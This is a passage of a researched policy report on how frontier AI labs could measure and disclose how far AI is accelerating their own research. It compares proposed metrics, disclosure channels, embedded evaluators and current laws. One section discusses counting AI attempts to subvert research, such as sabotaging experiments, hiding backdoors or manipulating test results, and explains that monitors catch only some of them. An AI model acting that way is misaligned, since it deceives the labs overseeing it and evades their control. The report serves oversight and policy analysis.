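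The most important assumption in Kwa's estimate of uplift is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before coding agents. Such records from that period would have settled it, but it is too late to collect them. Records begun now would still give later estimates a more reliable baseline. The software would not record time spent thinking away from the screen, and many employees would dislike it. A company could also change the result by redefining the categories or moving people between projects.

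Another metric counts incidents in which AI tries to subvert the research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, hiding a backdoor in code or manipulating test results. This count would show whether a lab still controls the work it has handed to agents, which matters more as the pace rises, but it is a poor measure of speed.

The simplest way for a lab to report fewer incidents is to look less carefully. If it finds 20, there were about 25 if its monitors catch 80% of attempts, but about 50 if they catch only 40%. Labs should therefore report a detection rate with the count. They can estimate this rate by instructing a model to misbehave in a controlled copy of their research environment, though real attempts may be harder to catch than staged ones. METR, an outside evaluator, reports that staff who spent three weeks testing the monitoring systems at Anthropic, and later at OpenAI, discovered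 new vulnerabilities at both.

Several of the other metrics concern decisions and oversight:

| Metric | What it would show | Who has the data | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's part in major decisions, such as starting a training run | How much judgment people have handed over | Staff who approve the decisions | They may understate AI's part to protect their reputations |
| Defects in AI-generated work, by level of human review | Whether review is keeping up | Engineering teams | Companies may define defects and review differently |
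| Number of researchers on each team | Whether AI is replacing staff | Personnel departments, and partly LinkedIn | Hiring can continue as long as some steps need people |
| Actions AI may take without approval | How much independence agents officially have | Teams that set agents' permissions | Practice may differ, and approval may be a formality |

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics lag. The metrics could also miss the most important change. Suppose AI does 95% of the steps in research, but people still choose the direction and the rest of the work has to wait for them. When AI takes over the last 5%, the measured share of automation barely rises, although progress may suddenly become much faster.

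### CSET's indicators

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University brought together lab employees, academics, forecasters and policy experts to discuss the same problem. The resulting report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), pays less attention to oversight and more to signs that research is speeding up. One of these signs is the internal-public gap, which is not among the 14 metrics of Chan and colleagues. The report describes it as relatively easy to report.

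CSET's list also includes the size and difficulty of the tasks that staff give to AI. One measure is the fraction of improvements for which AI would deserve to be first author. Another compares the computing used for experiments designed by AI with the computing used for those designed by people. The second measure would be harder to inflate than a count of AI suggestions, because a lab short of chips is unlikely to give many of them to AI-designed experiments unless it trusts the AI's judgment.

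The report marks only two signs from inside companies as both especially valuable and easy to collect: a direct measurement of research progress, such as compute efficiency, and researchers' own impressions. Those impressions are useful despite the trouble with staff surveys, because a researcher who can't say whether AI makes the work two or four times as fast can still say which tasks the newest model has taken over.

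Toner and colleagues warn that better data may not end the disagreement about takeoff. If a lab reported that AI did 90% of its research tasks, people who expect a takeoff would see a lab close to full automation, while people who expect a plateau would point to the remaining 10% as the bottleneck.

### Cotra's two proposals

Ajeya Cotra made two more specific proposals in an interview with 80,000 Hours, before she joined METR. The first is that each company publish the best score any of its models has reached, including unreleased ones, on a fixed schedule, such as every three months. Companies usually publish scores when they release a model, so the public record depends on their release schedule. Anthropic staff could use Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before its announcement, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues.

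Anthropic's August 2026 risk report came close to what Cotra wants. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed its unreleased Model 2's score on a test of how well AI can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. The information was about a month old when it appeared, which Zvi considered a long delay at the current pace.

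Fixed dates would not stop a company from choosing tests that make its models look good or training its models to do well on them. Cotra also expects every benchmark to saturate, and she doubts that benchmarks alone would persuade anyone to sound an alarm.

Her second proposal concerns pull requests, the proposed changes that engineers submit to a shared codebase. She would like to know what fraction are both written and reviewed mainly by AI. The share of code that AI writes is already close to its maximum at some labs, and it doesn't show whether people still have to check everything. In this invented example, a lab has 500 hours a week for human review, and a person needs half an hour for each change:

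| Changes mainly written by AI | Changes mainly written and reviewed by AI | Changes the lab can merge in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 1,000 |
| 95% | 60% | 2,500 |
| 95% | 90% | 10,000 |

The first column stays the same while the lab's capacity rises tenfold. Cotra's figure also shows how much authority a company has given to AI. She argues that research can become extremely fast only if AI also does most of the management and approval, because people can't keep up.

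A company could lower the figure by having employees click "approve" on changes they haven't read, or raise it by splitting trivial work into many small changes. A high figure could also mean that the company has become careless. The figure would be more informative alongside the defect rate that Chan and colleagues propose. The closest published number is the share of code changes that Google DeepMind's staff hand over entirely to an agent.

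### Public, confidential or pooled

Cotra would rather have these figures published than sent only to a government office. Nobody yet knows which indicators matter most, so she wants many researchers to analyze them and argue about what should trigger an alarm. An office with 10 or even 50 people might not understand the data quickly enough, or have the confidence to act on it. She compares an alarm about a takeoff to the early warnings about COVID, which required all of society to pay attention. She says it would carry particular weight if a known skeptic such as Arvind Narayanan examined the data and changed his mind.

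Companies have reasons to object. Cotra acknowledges that reporting a fast rate of discovery would encourage competitors to copy the company, while a slow rate would disappoint investors. Anthropic used a similar argument to defend its redactions of METR's report, adding that the details could help others speed up. The risk of helping competitors is a weak reason to withhold test scores, which companies already publish for released models, or the share of changes that AI reviews. But a lab that learns only that its rival has doubled its pace may still move more chips and staff to automating its own research.

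A confidential channel would reduce this risk. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set one up for the most sensitive metrics, such as subversion incidents and the distribution of computing. Toner and colleagues suggest giving the government details and the public a more general report. Some participants in their workshop had found companies quite willing to share information with officials informally, and worried that a strict legal duty would give company lawyers more control over what officials hear.

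Britain's AI Security Institute has unusually good access to the labs' models before release, but *Signals in the Noise* (2026) warns that depending on companies for access can lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees.

Companies could also send their figures to a third party that publishes only an industry total or average. With so few frontier labs, this protects each lab's figure less than it seems to. Suppose three labs all report a progress speed-up of 1, and a year later one of them reports 2. The published average rises to 1.33. Each of the other two labs knows its own figure is still 1, so it can work out that its rivals' figures add up to 3 and guess what each one is. The public sees only a moderate rise across the industry and can't tell that one lab is pulling ahead.

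### Evaluators inside the labs

An outside evaluator can see sensitive records without publishing them, but how much the public learns depends on the terms of the arrangement. METR assessed four companies in early 2026, and Cotra describes the limits it worked under in a post on Planned Obsolescence. METR had to explain how each question related to the risk of misaligned AI. It could ask about specific worries, but could not make open requests such as "describe your training process in detail". A friend of Cotra's compared the assessment to inspecting a building's security by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss everything the companies had shared.

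Embedded evaluators would have access more like that of employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that labs start hosting them now. The evaluators would first cover the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment. This list does not include the pace of research, so an outsider interested in acceleration would want it added.

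They also list disclosure among the questions that such arrangements have to settle. METR's investigation at Anthropic shows why. METR had extensive access, but the company still redacted some of the key findings. An agreement could name in advance a few figures that the evaluator may always publish. The company could still protect its methods, but it couldn't remove one of those figures because it disliked the result.

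### Whistleblowers, leaks and staff statements

Employees may notice a takeoff before any official report describes it. Toner and colleagues point out that most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and doubling the speed of AI research is not illegal. California's SB 53 added protections for employees of frontier labs.

Leaks can provide early information, but they are hard to use. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones. Even if that is right, outsiders can't use the report to measure the gap or tell whether it is growing. Cotra thinks that information about a takeoff would probably leak, but that rumors at San Francisco parties can't move governments in Washington, London or Brussels the way undisputed official figures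 can.

Public statements by staff are easier to verify because the people who make them can be identified. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. By September, researchers had publicly resigned over fears that labs were racing to build systems they couldn't control, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Resigning is a more credible signal than signing a letter because it means giving up a job.

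After METR's report in November, Zvi argued that nobody should have been surprised, because people with inside information had been warning for months that progress was accelerating. Employees see evidence that outsiders don't, but those who speak up are probably more worried than their colleagues, and most have seen only part of their own company's research. Many were also warning about safety in general. Their statements are a good reason to demand figures, but outsiders can't tell from them whether a lab is moving 1.3 or 3 times as fast as before.

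### What current rules require

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Developers must also send California's emergency services office regular summaries of any assessments of these risks. New York's RAISE Act likewise relies on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents. Neither law requires a company to report how fast its models are improving or how much of its research is done by AI.

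The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act requires some disclosure of training compute, which could help outsiders rule out larger training runs as the cause of an acceleration. But Toner and colleagues note that the Act may not apply to models a company uses only internally and outside the EU. They also found that neither the Code nor SB 53 reveals much about how far companies have automated their research.

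US federal policy focuses on model releases. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). A model that a lab keeps for its own research has no release date, so it could speed up that research without ever coming under the framework. Outsiders also can't easily check how the framework works, since in early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

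A company can comply with most of these rules by describing its procedures, and that description can stay the same even if its pace of development doubles. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) therefore recommends that regulators consider also requiring companies to report operational figures regularly.

### Proposals from 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Such tools would need a way to measure the pace, but the letter doesn't specify which figures companies should report.

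In March 2025, METR recommended that the US government measure how far leading developers had automated their research. In June it proposed that companies share the capabilities of internal models even if they never release them, according to a summary by PulseAugur. It acknowledged that such disclosure could discourage companies from looking for risks, and suggested that they share some information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

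The assessment Cotra described was a trial of this approach. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about trends in the pace of progress. METR considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising than assessments of a single model at its release.

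In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for permanent embedded evaluators. They would check whether a company follows its stated practices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Sam Altman said OpenAI would adopt the idea too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

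On November 30, Amodei proposed that the law require evaluators, and risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) also describes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. Anthropic plans to test a 14-day wait, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

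A waiting period could improve disclosure as a side effect. To enforce it, someone outside the company would have to know when each model finished training and when researchers began using it. If regulators published those dates along with each model's scores, outsiders could measure the speed of progress without waiting for a release.

Anthropic's earlier proposals were less useful for this purpose. Quartz (2026) reports that in June the company listed AI-accelerated AI development among four catastrophic risks that a federal law should address. But the draft bill it showed lawmakers in October would let the government block a model only over biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would also override some state laws, including California's. In November Amodei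 instead favored a federal minimum that states could exceed.

Two other proposals go much further. One, internal model transparency, would require a lab that uses a model internally to offer it to researchers at competing labs, and possibly to outside evaluators. Those given access could then test the model themselves, and the lab would gain less from keeping it secret. But the lab could offer a weakened version or charge a prohibitive price. Lagging labs would also gain a better research tool, which might speed up the whole field.

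The AI Futures Project goes further by proposing "total research transparency" as part of its plan for a US-China agreement. Everyone could see almost anything a lab's own researchers can see, including training code and experimental results, but model weights and customer data would stay protected. Outsiders could then measure progress directly. Cotra finds the idea attractive after her experience with questionnaires and redactions, but she concedes it would eliminate extremely valuable trade secrets and much of the US lead over China. She expects the world to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors.
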